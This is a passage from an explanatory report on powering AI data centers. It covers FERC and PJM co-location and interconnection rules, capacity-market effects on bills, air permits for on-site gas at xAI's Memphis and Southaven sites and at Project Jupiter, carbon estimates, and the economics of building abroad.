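In February 2025, after Susquehanna, FERC opened a broader inquiry into PJM's rules for co-located load and combined it with a complaint from Constellation. On December 18, 2025, FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding* (2025) found the rules "unjust and unreasonable", the legal finding that allows FERC to replace them.

The rules did not make clear which transmission service a co-located data center had to buy, so utilities had improvised. The rules included no service for a customer that could limit how much power it took from the grid, and no way to charge a customer for regulation and black start if it drew no energy. FERC also found that the rules for behind-the-meter generation were out of date.

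Those rules let a customer subtract its on-site generation from its demand before PJM calculated its transmission charges, a practice called netting. National Law Review's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* (2025) explains that PJM had written them for much smaller sites, such as a warehouse with solar panels. A 500 MW data center with a 500 MW plant could net its demand to zero. PJM would not have planned any generation for it, but could suddenly have to find 500 MW if the plant failed.

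FERC told PJM to limit netting and to create three new services for customers that don't need, or can't yet get, the ordinary kind.

| Service | What the customer may draw | What happens when the grid is short | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network service (existing) | Its whole demand at any time | PJM protects it as firm service | Permanent |
| Interim network service (new) | As much as PJM can deliver reliably | PJM cuts it before firm customers | Until the grid upgrades are finished |
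| Firm contract demand (new) | Up to an agreed number of megawatts | PJM protects it as firm service | At least one year |
| Non-firm contract demand (new) | Up to the amount it reserves, which may be zero | PJM cuts it before firm customers | One hour to one month at a time |

Interim service is for a data center that wants ordinary service but is still waiting for new lines. The data center pays the normal transmission rate but nothing for generating capacity, because PJM hasn't promised it any. The contract services suit a site that can mostly supply itself. It could reserve firm service for part of its demand and add non-firm service when there is room on the grid. It would need equipment that physically stops it from drawing more than those services allow.

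FERC also protected the region from losing existing plants. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, a generator may not withdraw capacity from the grid to serve a co-located customer until all the network upgrades needed for reliability are in service. The generator must pay for those upgrades.

### PJM's compliance and the missing national rule

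PJM filed most of its new rules in February 2026. In June, FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) accepted some, rejected others and required PJM to file again within 60 days.

National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports that a customer may net no more than 50 MW of load at one location, so the 500 MW data center in the example would pay for 450 MW of network service. Sites that had contracts for on-site power by December 18, 2025 stay under the old rules until those contracts end, and other existing customers have until December 2028 to adjust. FERC also clarified that sites with behind-the-meter generation may choose the new contract services instead.

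FERC rejected PJM's proposal to make each data center reserve enough contract service to cover its entire demand, which would have removed most of the benefit of having a plant on site. FERC also found too little evidence for an extra charge on customers that reserve no service but share the grid's frequency. Those customers must still pay for regulation and black start on their full demand. A customer that exceeds its reservation pays double the firm rate, and one that fails twice to cut its use when ordered loses the service.

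PJM proposed to start the new services on June 1, 2029, because it first has to change its capacity market and its software. FERC called the matter urgent and asked PJM to explain whether any of the services could begin earlier. A data center company that wanted to follow the rules in late 2026 knew fairly well what PJM would offer, but might have had to wait more than two years to buy it.

A national rule is further away. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider how large customers connect to the transmission system nationwide. FERC promised a response in its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026), but in June it took the narrower step of ordering PJM and five other regional grid operators to defend their rules or propose better ones. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that these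 orders do not change any tariff. According to McGuireWoods, another law firm, FERC did not close the national proceeding and left open the possibility of rules for regions without such an operator.

The caution is probably about jurisdiction, because states control sales to end customers and a federal rule on connecting data centers comes close to regulating those sales. White & Case, also a law firm, explains that FERC justifies acting on the grounds that the network upgrades large customers need affect transmission rates, which FERC regulates. David LaCerte, a FERC commissioner, warned the grid operators that FERC would dictate solutions if they failed to address its concerns, as Howland reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

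The operators responded on November 16, 2026. Besides PJM's plan for a single one-year study, Howland lists proposals on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency. These were still proposals in early December 2026.

### Connecting sooner by accepting cuts

Utilities build the grid to meet demand in the few hours when it is highest, which leaves much of the grid with spare capacity the rest of the year. A data center that can cut its power use in those hours could in principle connect before anyone builds new power plants for it.

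In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load the grid could serve if the new customers cut their use at peak times. They added a constant load to nine years of hourly demand in each of 22 regions that cover most of the United States, and assumed that the new customers cut back whenever the total would have passed the region's past seasonal peak. If those customers gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity, the regions could serve 76 GW of new load, about a tenth of national peak demand. They could serve 98 GW at 0.5 percent and 126 GW at 1 percent.

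At the lowest of these levels, customers would face cuts during about 85 hours a year, with each cut lasting 1.7 hours on average. In most of those hours, they would keep at least half of their power. Losing 0.25 percent of a year's computing on a 1 GW site costs $29 million in rent, while a year's delay costs at least $2.9 billion on the assumptions used earlier. The site can avoid the $29 million loss if batteries or backup generators power it during the cuts.

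Berkeley Lab's projection implies that the average draw of US data centers will rise by about 52 GW between 2024 and 2030, which is well below the 76 GW. But Norris and colleagues counted generation and left out the limits of individual lines and substations, so their method can't establish that a particular site could connect. New data centers also tend to cluster where there is good fiber and land, and a region such as northern Virginia can run out of spare capacity while others have plenty.

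PJM tried to turn this idea into a rule, often called "connect and manage". Its August 2026 plan applied to new customers of 50 MW or more. From June 2027, those without new generation of their own would lose power first in a shortage, unless they contracted for new capacity. PJM would also stop buying capacity for the customers it could cut, starting with the auction for 2029/30.

FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. Gayed quotes its finding that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", a matter for the states. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that the plan also appeared discriminatory. FERC kept only the 50 MW definition and a register of large customers. PJM's independent market monitor had wanted a stricter approach that would make a data center wait until there was enough generation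 and transmission to serve it. The trade publication RTO Insider reported that FERC also denied the monitor's complaint on that subject.

Texas has gone further because its grid lies mostly outside FERC's authority over rates, so the state has powers that FERC holds elsewhere. In June 2025 its legislature passed Senate Bill 6 (SB6), which covers customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator, ERCOT, cut them off in an emergency before it starts rolling blackouts for households. ERCOT can also direct large customers to switch to their backup generators. Customers seeking to connect must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether they have filed similar requests elsewhere in the state.

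SB6 also covers Texas deals like the one at Susquehanna, where a data center takes power directly from an existing plant. These deals need approval from the state's utility commission, which can attach conditions. A plant that used to serve the grid must be able to return that capacity within 30 minutes when ERCOT needs it. During those hours the data center has to cut its use or switch to another source, but it can use the plant the rest of the year.

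Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer, argued in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives* (2026) that customers who are ready to cut their demand will get power faster. That is likely in Texas, but in PJM it depends on services that do not exist yet and on whether the states will write the rules that FERC would not let PJM write.

### What data centers do to other people's bills

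Much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and sells 100 TWh, so it has to charge $100 per MWh to cover them. If data centers buy another 10 TWh and the utility doesn't have to build anything, the charge falls to $91. If it has to add $1.5 billion a year in new plants and lines, the charge rises to about $105. Every customer pays the higher charge unless the regulator assigns the new costs to the data centers.

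Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle found that US states where electricity demand grew faster from 2019 to 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Developers often cite this result, but grids had more spare capacity then than they do now, so it may not hold for the much larger growth expected by 2030.

Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, may be a better guide. Its legislature's research staff concluded in December 2024 that data centers were paying the full cost of their service under existing rates. But the staff expected that by 2040, growing demand would add $14 to $37, before inflation, to the monthly bill of a typical household served by Dominion, the main utility.

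The capacity market shows how both findings can be true. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have capacity available in a future year, and every plant selected receives the same price. When supply is tight, a few extra gigawatts of demand can raise the price customers pay for all capacity, so a data center can pay its full share and still make electricity more expensive for its neighbors.

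PJM's price went from $28.92 per MW-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 the following year. It would have risen further without a cap. For 2028/29 it cleared at the cap of $325, which makes the year's total $16.4 billion. Gayed cites a simulation that put the uncapped price at about $555. For a household that uses 2 kilowatts in the peak hour, the rise from $28.92 to $325 adds about $18 a month:

0.002 MW × ($325 − $28.92) × 30.4 days = $18

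PJM's market monitor reran three of the auctions without existing or forecast data centers. It attributed $23.1 billion of the cost to them, almost half the total for 2025/26 through 2027/28. This is the strongest evidence that data centers have already raised bills. Other factors also pushed the price up, including plant closures and PJM's lower estimates of how reliable gas plants are in extreme weather, but the monitor held those constant.

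Some of that demand may never appear. FERC (2026) cites PJM's finding that the 2027/28 auction fell 6.6 GW short of what the region needs, and the next one fell 6.8 GW short. PJM then planned a one-time "backstop" purchase of 6.8 GW from new plants. In November 2026, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, Jefferies analysts estimated that PJM might need as little as 0.63 GW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the lower forecasts are right, households have been paying partly for data centers that have been proposed but not built.

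### Making the data centers pay

The usual remedy is a special tariff for large customers. Ohio approved one of the best-known, for the utility AEP Ohio, in July 2025. A new data center larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. It must also show that it can afford this, and it must pay a fee if it cancels.

The tariff cut requests for power from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the data centers behind the dropped requests would never have been built, so the tariff didn't reduce real demand by the full 17 GW, but it gave the utility a much better idea of what to build. Serious developers have some reason to welcome the shorter queue.

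A minimum payment protects other customers from the cost of an unused substation. It does little about the regional capacity price, and it may not cover transmission lines whose costs a grid operator spreads across many customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that utilities in seven PJM states passed about $4.3 billion in data center connection costs on to their customers in 2024. After FERC's June orders, consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC had still not addressed who pays for network upgrades, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

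Seven companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House in March 2026. They promised to build, bring or buy the generation their data centers need, and to pay for it and for the grid upgrades those data centers require, whether or not they use the power. The pledge is voluntary. To enforce it, a regulator would have to know which power plants or lines each data center made necessary, and most utility accounts don't record that.

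The federal government seems to recognize this problem. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy urged PJM in October to track whether each large project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled, so that PJM can assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible. The question of who pays has also held up the backstop purchase. FERC accepted the basic design in September but suspended it for five months, and Troutman Energy Report lists the division of costs among the three issues FERC wants to examine.

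None of these payments would seriously hurt an AI company. At $325 per MW-day, a megawatt of capacity costs about $119,000 a year. A site with 1 GW of IT capacity that draws 1,200 MW would pay $142 million a year, or a little over 1 percent of its rent. Even at $555, the average price cap that FERC accepted for the backstop, the cost would be about 2 percent. The companies can pay for their effect on the grid, including much of the cost they now impose on others, if regulators can agree on how to charge them.

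### The developers' reply

Developers mostly accept that they should pay, but they complain that paying doesn't get them connected soon enough. There is a lot of support for that complaint in PJM's record. The new transmission services may not start until 2029, and FERC rejected the plan that would have let more data centers connect in exchange for accepting power cuts. PJM's proposed one-year study would shorten only part of the wait.

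New power plants are also slow to join the grid. After several years of high prices, only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades cleared in the auction for 2028/29, less than half of what one 1.2 GW campus would draw. Howland's *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects* (2026) describes a fast track for new plants of at least 250 MW. PJM will consider up to ten a year for two years, and each must be able to start operating within three years. A developer that already owns its chips would lose about $35 billion in rent per GW by waiting those three years, while a plant of its own would cost $5–10 billion.

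On this view, on-site power also helps other customers. A data center that brings its own new generation doesn't bid up the price of existing capacity, and if it later connects to the grid, its plant may supply power in a shortage. FERC commissioner David Rosner made a similar argument in his concurrence to the December 2025 order, quoted by Mondaq, writing that if a large customer beside a plant can "operate in a way that lowers grid costs, we should let it".

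Supporters of the grid can accept most of this for a plant that is new and connected. They object more strongly to deals like the first one at Susquehanna, which took power from an existing plant, and to permanently off-grid sites, whose spare generators can never supply anyone else. The interim service that FERC ordered would suit both sides fairly well. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* predicts that the service will let data centers and new generation connect before the upgrades are complete. A developer could then start with its own plant, use the grid when there is room, and begin paying transmission charges years earlier than under the present rules. But a company with chips in storage has little reason to wait for PJM to offer the service.

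## The case for limiting construction: air pollution, permits and local consent

The argument over tariffs and connection rules is mostly between companies and regulators. People who live near the new plants say that a private gas plant pollutes their air and will probably run for decades, and that officials often approve it before the neighbors know how big it is.

Civil-rights groups add that these neighbors are often Black or Hispanic and already live beside more than their share of industry. Southwest Memphis, where xAI built Colossus 1, has an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas power station. Climate groups worry more about how long the plants will run. Cassandra Ceballos of the environmental group Earthworks makes that argument in *Project Jupiter in New Mexico* (2026), whose subtitle calls the data center a "would-be fossil fuel polluter for decades to come".

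The opponents want different things. Sierra Club Rio Grande Chapter's *1,500 New Mexicans Agree* asked for a public hearing on that project, while the NAACP wants a court to stop xAI from running a gas plant in Mississippi. Nearly all rely on air permits, because an off-grid plant may need no other approval that gives neighbors a say.

### How an air permit works

Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution. State or county agencies issue most of these permits. They start from a plant's potential to emit, which is the most it could release in a year running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours. They may then subtract any emissions that legally enforceable limits would prevent.

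The most important pollutants from gas plants are usually nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when fuel burns in air. They irritate the lungs and react in sunlight to make ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The agency compares the plant's potential to emit with a set of thresholds, measured in short tons (2,000 pounds) a year.

| Where the line applies | Tons a year | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
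| Most plants, including engines and simple turbines, where the air meets federal standards | 250 of one pollutant | The best available controls, a study of the effect on local air, and a review that can take a year |
| Plants in 28 listed industries, generally including combined-cycle gas plants, in the same areas | 100 of one pollutant | The same |
| Plants in areas that fail the ozone standard | 100 of NOx, falling to 50, 25 or 10 where the smog is worse | The lowest emission rate achievable, and cuts at other polluters to offset the new emissions |
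| Nearly all plants, anywhere | 100 of one pollutant | A federal operating permit, which gathers the plant's limits in one document but adds few new ones |

Toxic pollutants have separate, lower thresholds of 10 tons a year for any one pollutant and 25 tons for all combined. Carbon dioxide has no threshold because the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that greenhouse gases alone cannot subject a plant to the stricter review. A plant can therefore emit millions of tons of carbon dioxide and still count as a minor source.

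Suppose a 250 MW plant emits 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour and runs all year:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 million g = 219 metric tons = 241 short tons

The plant's emissions stay just under the 250-ton limit. Where the limit is 25 tons, a plant with the same emission rate could be no larger than about 26 MW.

A gas turbine without a catalyst in its exhaust emits more, around 0.43 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate the same 250 MW plant could emit 1,038 tons and would need the full review. Its owner can avoid the review by accepting an enforceable cap, which could mean running no more than about 2,100 hours a year or installing a catalyst to lower the rate. Lawyers call a plant capped this way a synthetic minor source.

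These caps are legal and reduce pollution, but opponents object when a developer sets a cap just below the threshold or splits one project into two so that each half stays under it. Maslyn Locke of the New Mexico Environmental Law Center told KANW (2025), a public radio station, that she had seen other applications that were "right under the limit".

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI began running truck-mounted turbines at Colossus 1 in 2024 without an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department accepted that the machines were exempt because each would stay in place for less than 364 days. That exemption was meant for portable equipment such as generators on construction sites.

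In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the plant, took aerial photographs of 35 turbines with a total capacity of more than 400 MW. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running, but the center's thermal images showed heat from 33. The center estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of NOx a year, several times the 250-ton threshold.

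In July 2025, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW. The permit caps NOx at 87 tons a year and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, at 9.8 tons, just under the 10-ton threshold for a single toxic pollutant. If the turbines ran constantly, the NOx cap would equal about 0.04 grams per kilowatt-hour, a rate that requires catalysts. The permit therefore probably reduced pollution substantially, but the county issued it about a year after the first turbines started.

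There is little evidence on what people near the data center breathed. The city tested the air at three sites over two days in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. The law center objected that the tests left out ozone. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data and found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the data center had risen 79 percent since xAI arrived. But peaks can depend on a few bad days, and satellites measure a whole column of air, most of it above people's heads. Neither result can establish whether the turbines have made anyone ill. Answering that question would require ground-level monitoring for a year or more, preferably starting before the plant began operating.

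For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis and the power plant in Southaven, just across the Mississippi border. Mississippi's environmental regulator treated turbines on trailers as mobile equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. The border also weakened local consent, because Memphis residents are downwind of the plant on some days but can't vote in the state that regulates it.

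In January 2026 the EPA issued a new rule for gas turbines that undercut the exemption by making clear that large turbines generally need permits even if they are portable or temporary. But it also set a looser NOx limit for turbines that stay at a site for up to two years than for permanent ones. In March, Mississippi's permit board approved the 41 permanent turbines at Southaven over residents' objections. The approval gave xAI a lawful way to run the site in future but did not resolve whether the company had broken the law with its temporary turbines.

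The NAACP sued over those turbines in spring 2026. It claims that xAI unlawfully installed and ran dozens of them, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the facility allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. (SpaceX now owns xAI.) The NOx figure equals what 1.2 GW of turbines without catalysts would emit if they ran all year, so it is plausible as a potential to emit, but actual emissions could be much lower.

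The NAACP is suing xAI under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law when the government doesn't. In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then have it dismissed. It argued that the NAACP cannot pursue the suit over the government's objection, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. The judge denied the request in October. In *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), the environmental law group Earthjustice calls citizen suits "an essential backstop" when regulators fail to act.

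The government has kept trying to stop the NAACP's pollution case against xAI. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports that by October 24 the government had filed a claim against the NAACP itself, asking the court to declare that the government may end the suit. xAI told a federal appeals court that the military relies on its AI model, Grok, for targeting.

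On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan. She also held that citizen suits do not unconstitutionally take enforcement away from the president. xAI has lost what looks like its best defense, but she has not decided whether it broke the law.

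Even if the NAACP wins, the decision may come after xAI has replaced the temporary turbines with permitted ones. Any fine would have to be very large to matter, because a gigawatt of chips brings in about $32 million a day at the rental price Microsoft pays Nebius.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, near the Mexican border. In September 2025, Doña Ana County commissioners approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds to finance it. The developers had told them that the first phase of the campus's private power plant would produce 700 to 900 MW, rising to perhaps 1 GW.

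Two months later, a company linked to the developer BorderPlex Digital Assets applied for air permits covering up to 2.8 GW. The Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use* reports that the company proposed 41 gas turbines in two groups, east and west, each with its own application. One group would emit 248.9 tons of NOx a year and the other 249.97 tons. Counted as a single plant, they would emit almost twice the 250-ton limit.

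Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, said the developers were "just trying to avoid regulation". Federal rules generally treat equipment as a single source if it has one owner, belongs to one industry and stands on adjoining land. Opponents argued that the two groups of generating equipment met that test. The state's air quality bureau accepted that both would power the same campus but counted them separately because their parcels do not touch. BorderPlex said the computers had to be close together, leaving room for generation only at two sites about 1.25 miles apart.

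The developer's explanation may be true, but geography does not easily explain why one design came within 1.1 tons of a legal limit and the other within 0.03 tons. Meeting the caps would also have required unusually good catalysts or leaving many of the turbines idle. If 2.8 GW ran all year, 499 tons would allow only 0.018 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, less than a fifth of the rate in the 250 MW example.

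The county had voted on the bonds without these figures. Two residents and a local nonprofit had already sued the commissioners in October, alleging they voted on an incomplete application. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center then complained that large portions of the permit applications were blacked out, and asked for notices in Spanish and more time for comments, according to *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access to Project Jupiter air* (Buffalo's Fire, 2025).

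New Mexico holds a hearing on an air permit like Project Jupiter's only if an outsider asks for one. Prokop (2026) reports in *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits* that the state agreed to a hearing in March 2026, after receiving more than 7,000 comments. James Kenney, the state's environment secretary, moved the deadline for a decision from April 22 to July 21, citing the hearing, the complexity of the application and the developer's upcoming changes to it.

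On April 27, another of the project's developers, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, applied to build a single plant with Bloom fuel cells in place of the turbines. The table lists the state's estimates for the new plant alongside the reductions that Oracle's *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026) claims relative to the turbine plan. The carbon figure comes from D'Ammassa's *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (2026).

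| Pollutant | Fuel-cell plant, tons a year | Reduction from the turbine plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 37.2 | 92% |
| Carbon monoxide | 161.2 | 67% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 124.0 | 38% |
| Fine particles | 75.4 | 83% |
| Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases | 10.1 million | 21% (carbon dioxide only) |

Even counted as a single plant, the new plant is well under the 250-ton threshold for every pollutant subject to it. It needs a federal operating permit because its carbon monoxide emissions exceed 100 tons. The paperwork gives little indication of its effect on the climate. The state's legal notice lists greenhouse gas emissions only as "more than" 75,000 tons, which is less than 1 percent of the projected amount.

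The switch addressed much of the complaint about smog, and opponents could claim some of the credit, but the dispute continued. State staff noticed that later modeling had doubled the estimated concentrations of some pollutants, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Bowling's *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* (2026) reports that residents also complained that someone had put their names on supportive comments without their consent.

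The dispute then centered on the timetable. Hearing officer Shepherd set the hearing for October 19. The developer's lawyer argued that this would leave the state too little time before its new deadline of November 23, and that her client would lose $325 million a month from November. Shepherd first said he would rather extend the deadline, but days later he moved the hearing up to September 14. One opponent told Source NM that "once this thing is built, it's really impossible to undo it". Others accused Shepherd of bias, and he withdrew from the case.

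In August the state's Supreme Court stayed the proceeding and an emergency permit to use water from a new well for construction (Willis 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*). New Energy Economy, a clean-energy group, had argued that a hearing was premature because the pipeline that would supply the gas did not yet have its own approvals. The court unanimously lifted the stay on September 17 and rejected the challenge (Salas 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

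By then the developers' schedule was in trouble. Work on the power plant had not started by mid-October. In early November the state and the developers jointly asked for a later hearing. The developers had never before asked for more time, and the finished buildings still had no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality*). The request left little chance of a decision by November 23.

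The complaint that projects are approved before neighbors can weigh in fits Memphis, where the turbines were already running, much better than New Mexico. At Jupiter, opponents got a hearing and a cleaner plant, and a year after the first applications the developer still couldn't start building. The opponents needed lawyers, thousands of comments and a state that must withhold the permit until it has heard them.

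### How much carbon the plants would emit

No single permit covers the plants' combined effect on the climate. Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, a Bloomberg News analysis, estimated it using data on 99 proposed on-site gas plants, totaling 126 GW, from BloombergNEF, an energy research firm with the same owner. They assumed that the plants would burn fuel at the rate of a typical single-cycle turbine and run at 60 percent of capacity. That gives 318 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 1,485 million from the entire US power industry in 2025. If the plants ran at full capacity, they would add about a third to the industry's emissions.

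Day and Chediak say developers probably won't build all of these plants, and a rough calculation supports them. At 60 percent of capacity, 126 GW would produce 662 TWh a year, slightly more than Berkeley Lab expects all US data centers, including those on the grid, to use in 2030. The 20 percent is better treated as an upper limit for this decade than as a forecast.

It is also a gross figure, because the same data centers would cause emissions if they used grid power. The effect of choosing on-site gas is the difference between the two. Burning gas produces about 53 kg of carbon dioxide per million Btu of heat, so a plant's emissions per unit of electricity depend largely on its efficiency.

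| Source of electricity | Carbon dioxide, grams per kWh |
|---|---|
| On-site turbine, 33–40% efficient | 450–550 |
| On-site engine, 40% efficient | 450 |
| On-site fuel cell, 49–57% efficient | 320–370 |
| New combined-cycle gas plant on the grid, 60% efficient | 300 |
| US grid average, 2025 | About 350 |
| Coal plant | About 1,000 |

An on-site engine or turbine therefore emits 30 to 55 percent more per unit of electricity than the average grid, while a fuel cell emits about the same. Supplying the 662 TWh from the grid at its average rate would produce 232 million tons of emissions. Using on-site gas instead would add 86 million tons, or about 6 percent of the power industry's total. Most of the combined 318 million tons would come from the growth in demand.

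The average can mislead, though, because existing wind farms and reactors don't produce more when a new data center connects. In the short run, the extra power comes mostly from older gas plants that were not running at full output, with emissions similar to those of on-site turbines. In some regions it comes from coal plants, which emit twice as much. Over a decade or more, it comes from whatever developers build to meet the demand, which could be an efficient gas plant or a wind farm.

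On-site gas looks no worse than the grid for the first few years but much worse after that, especially where the grid is getting cleaner. This supports the climate groups' emphasis on how long the plants will last. Two projects in West Texas, one for Amazon and one that Chevron is building for Microsoft, could together emit up to 45 million tons a year, according to their regulatory filings. Amazon and Microsoft say their climate goals haven't changed, and Amazon is looking at solar power and batteries for its site.

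### Faster approvals, and a pause in Texas

Several governments have made these plants easier to build. Ohio's HB 15 opened the market to private suppliers and shortened the deadlines for the state board that approves power plants. New Mexico's HB 93, also passed in 2025, allowed private microgrids such as Jupiter's. Critics complain that the law exempts these microgrids from the interim renewable-energy targets that utilities must meet before switching to carbon-free power in 2045. Jupiter's developers have promised to comply with the 2045 rule but have not explained how.

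The federal government has helped Jupiter with its fuel supply. Construction Owners, a trade publication, reports that the Bureau of Land Management used emergency procedures to review Jupiter's gas pipeline, which would run almost 18 miles and carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day. The Interior Department adopted those procedures in 2025 to cut environmental reviews from as much as a year to about two weeks.

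Deadlines like these help a developer that has chips on order, but they cut the time residents have to review the permit by the same number of weeks. Interpreting an air-quality model takes an expert, and a neighborhood group may need a month just to find one.

Texas has unexpectedly moved the other way. More than a third of the plants in BloombergNEF's data are there, and in November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". On August 3, 2026, he halted approvals for data centers that would connect to the state's grid until regulators had audited them. ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) lists tax breaks, power use and generation, and water use among the things developers must disclose.

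Texas Governor Abbott's pause on data center approvals did not at first cover off-grid sites, because they need no approval from the grid operator. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the pause could delay about 300 large data centers but did not cover many others. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers as well, until the grid operator and the state water board finish their audits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) quotes his order that the agency "will issue no permits sought by data center projects".

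That covers on-site gas generation, which needs an air permit wherever it connects. It is less clear whether that also covers a separate power company that applies for the permit in its own name, as many suppliers in this business would.

Abbott acted as local anger was growing ahead of his November reelection bid. He mostly cited the grid, water and who pays, and said little about air pollution. The pause is temporary, and Vistra and its partners announced their gas plant near Midland in December, so at least some investors seem to expect Texas to start issuing permits again. Still, Abbott, a Republican who had courted the industry, decided that slowing it down would be popular.

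### Cleaner machines and later grid connections

Developers reply that they can prevent most of the pollution with engineering, and on local air they have a good case. A catalyst removes most of the NOx from a turbine's exhaust, and emissions under the Memphis permit and from Jupiter's fuel cells are both far below those of uncontrolled turbines. Fuel cells also use little water once they are running. A neighbor who objects only to smog should want regulators to require this equipment before the plant starts, but has less reason to oppose the plant itself.

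The case for Jupiter's fuel cells is weaker on carbon. Oracle says they could run on hydrogen or biogas, but only "once these fuel sources become commercially available" and practical at the scale the campus needs. Until then they will use natural gas and emit only a fifth less carbon than the turbines they replaced.

Oracle also argues that the project would benefit the county. It promises about 4,000 construction jobs, 1,500 lasting jobs supported by the project, $360 million in payments to the county and $50 million for local water systems. It says it will pay all of the campus's energy costs, so none will be passed on to other customers. These are real benefits for a county of Doña Ana's size, though the people who get the jobs may not be the ones who live closest to the plant.

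The other common reply is that the plant is only bridge power, used until the data center connects to the grid. After that, the generators may run as backup for only a few dozen hours a year, which would cut their emissions by more than 99 percent. Carbon emissions overall would fall by less than local pollution, because the grid's power plants would then supply the computers. Owners can also move rented turbines to another site and run them there.

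Residents have more reason to believe a developer's promise that its onsite power plant is only a bridge to grid power if the developer has a firm date for its grid connection and would lose something by missing it. A regulator could write the promise into the air permit by reducing the plant's permitted hours from the date the connection is due. A developer that really intends the plant as a bridge would give up very little by agreeing.

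## The case for building in countries with power to spare

A company that can't get a grid connection or an air permit in the United States can look for a country that will give it both. OpenAI, Microsoft, several host governments and the US Commerce Department all support building abroad. They argue that some countries have spare electricity now, that a willing government can approve a site quickly, and that allies who can't get American AI systems will buy Chinese ones. The electricity argument is strong for a handful of countries, but the argument about China is weaker, at least for chips.

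### Why availability matters more than price

Power in the Gulf is cheap. Energy Connects, a trade publication, puts industrial prices in Saudi Arabia and the UAE at $30–50 per MWh in *AI infrastructure is an energy decision before it is a technology decision*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, uses a US average of $83 in its model of data center costs. Suppose a company saves $30 per MWh on 1 GW drawn all year:

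1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $30 = $263 million a year

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that a site with 1 GW of IT capacity costs $37.9 billion to build and equip. The yearly saving is 0.7 percent of that investment and about 3 percent of the site's yearly costs, which are $8.5 billion in Epoch's model when the cost of the chips and buildings is spread over their lifetimes. Electricity accounts for only about $590 million of those yearly costs, so even free power would save the owner no more each year than about 19 days' rent at the price Microsoft pays Nebius.

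At the 10 percent discount rate used earlier, saving $263 million a year for 15 years is worth $2.0 billion today. A year's delay costs $2.9 billion per GW if the company can put off buying its chips. Fifteen years of cheaper power is therefore worth about as much as opening eight months sooner, or about two months sooner if the company already has its chips in storage.

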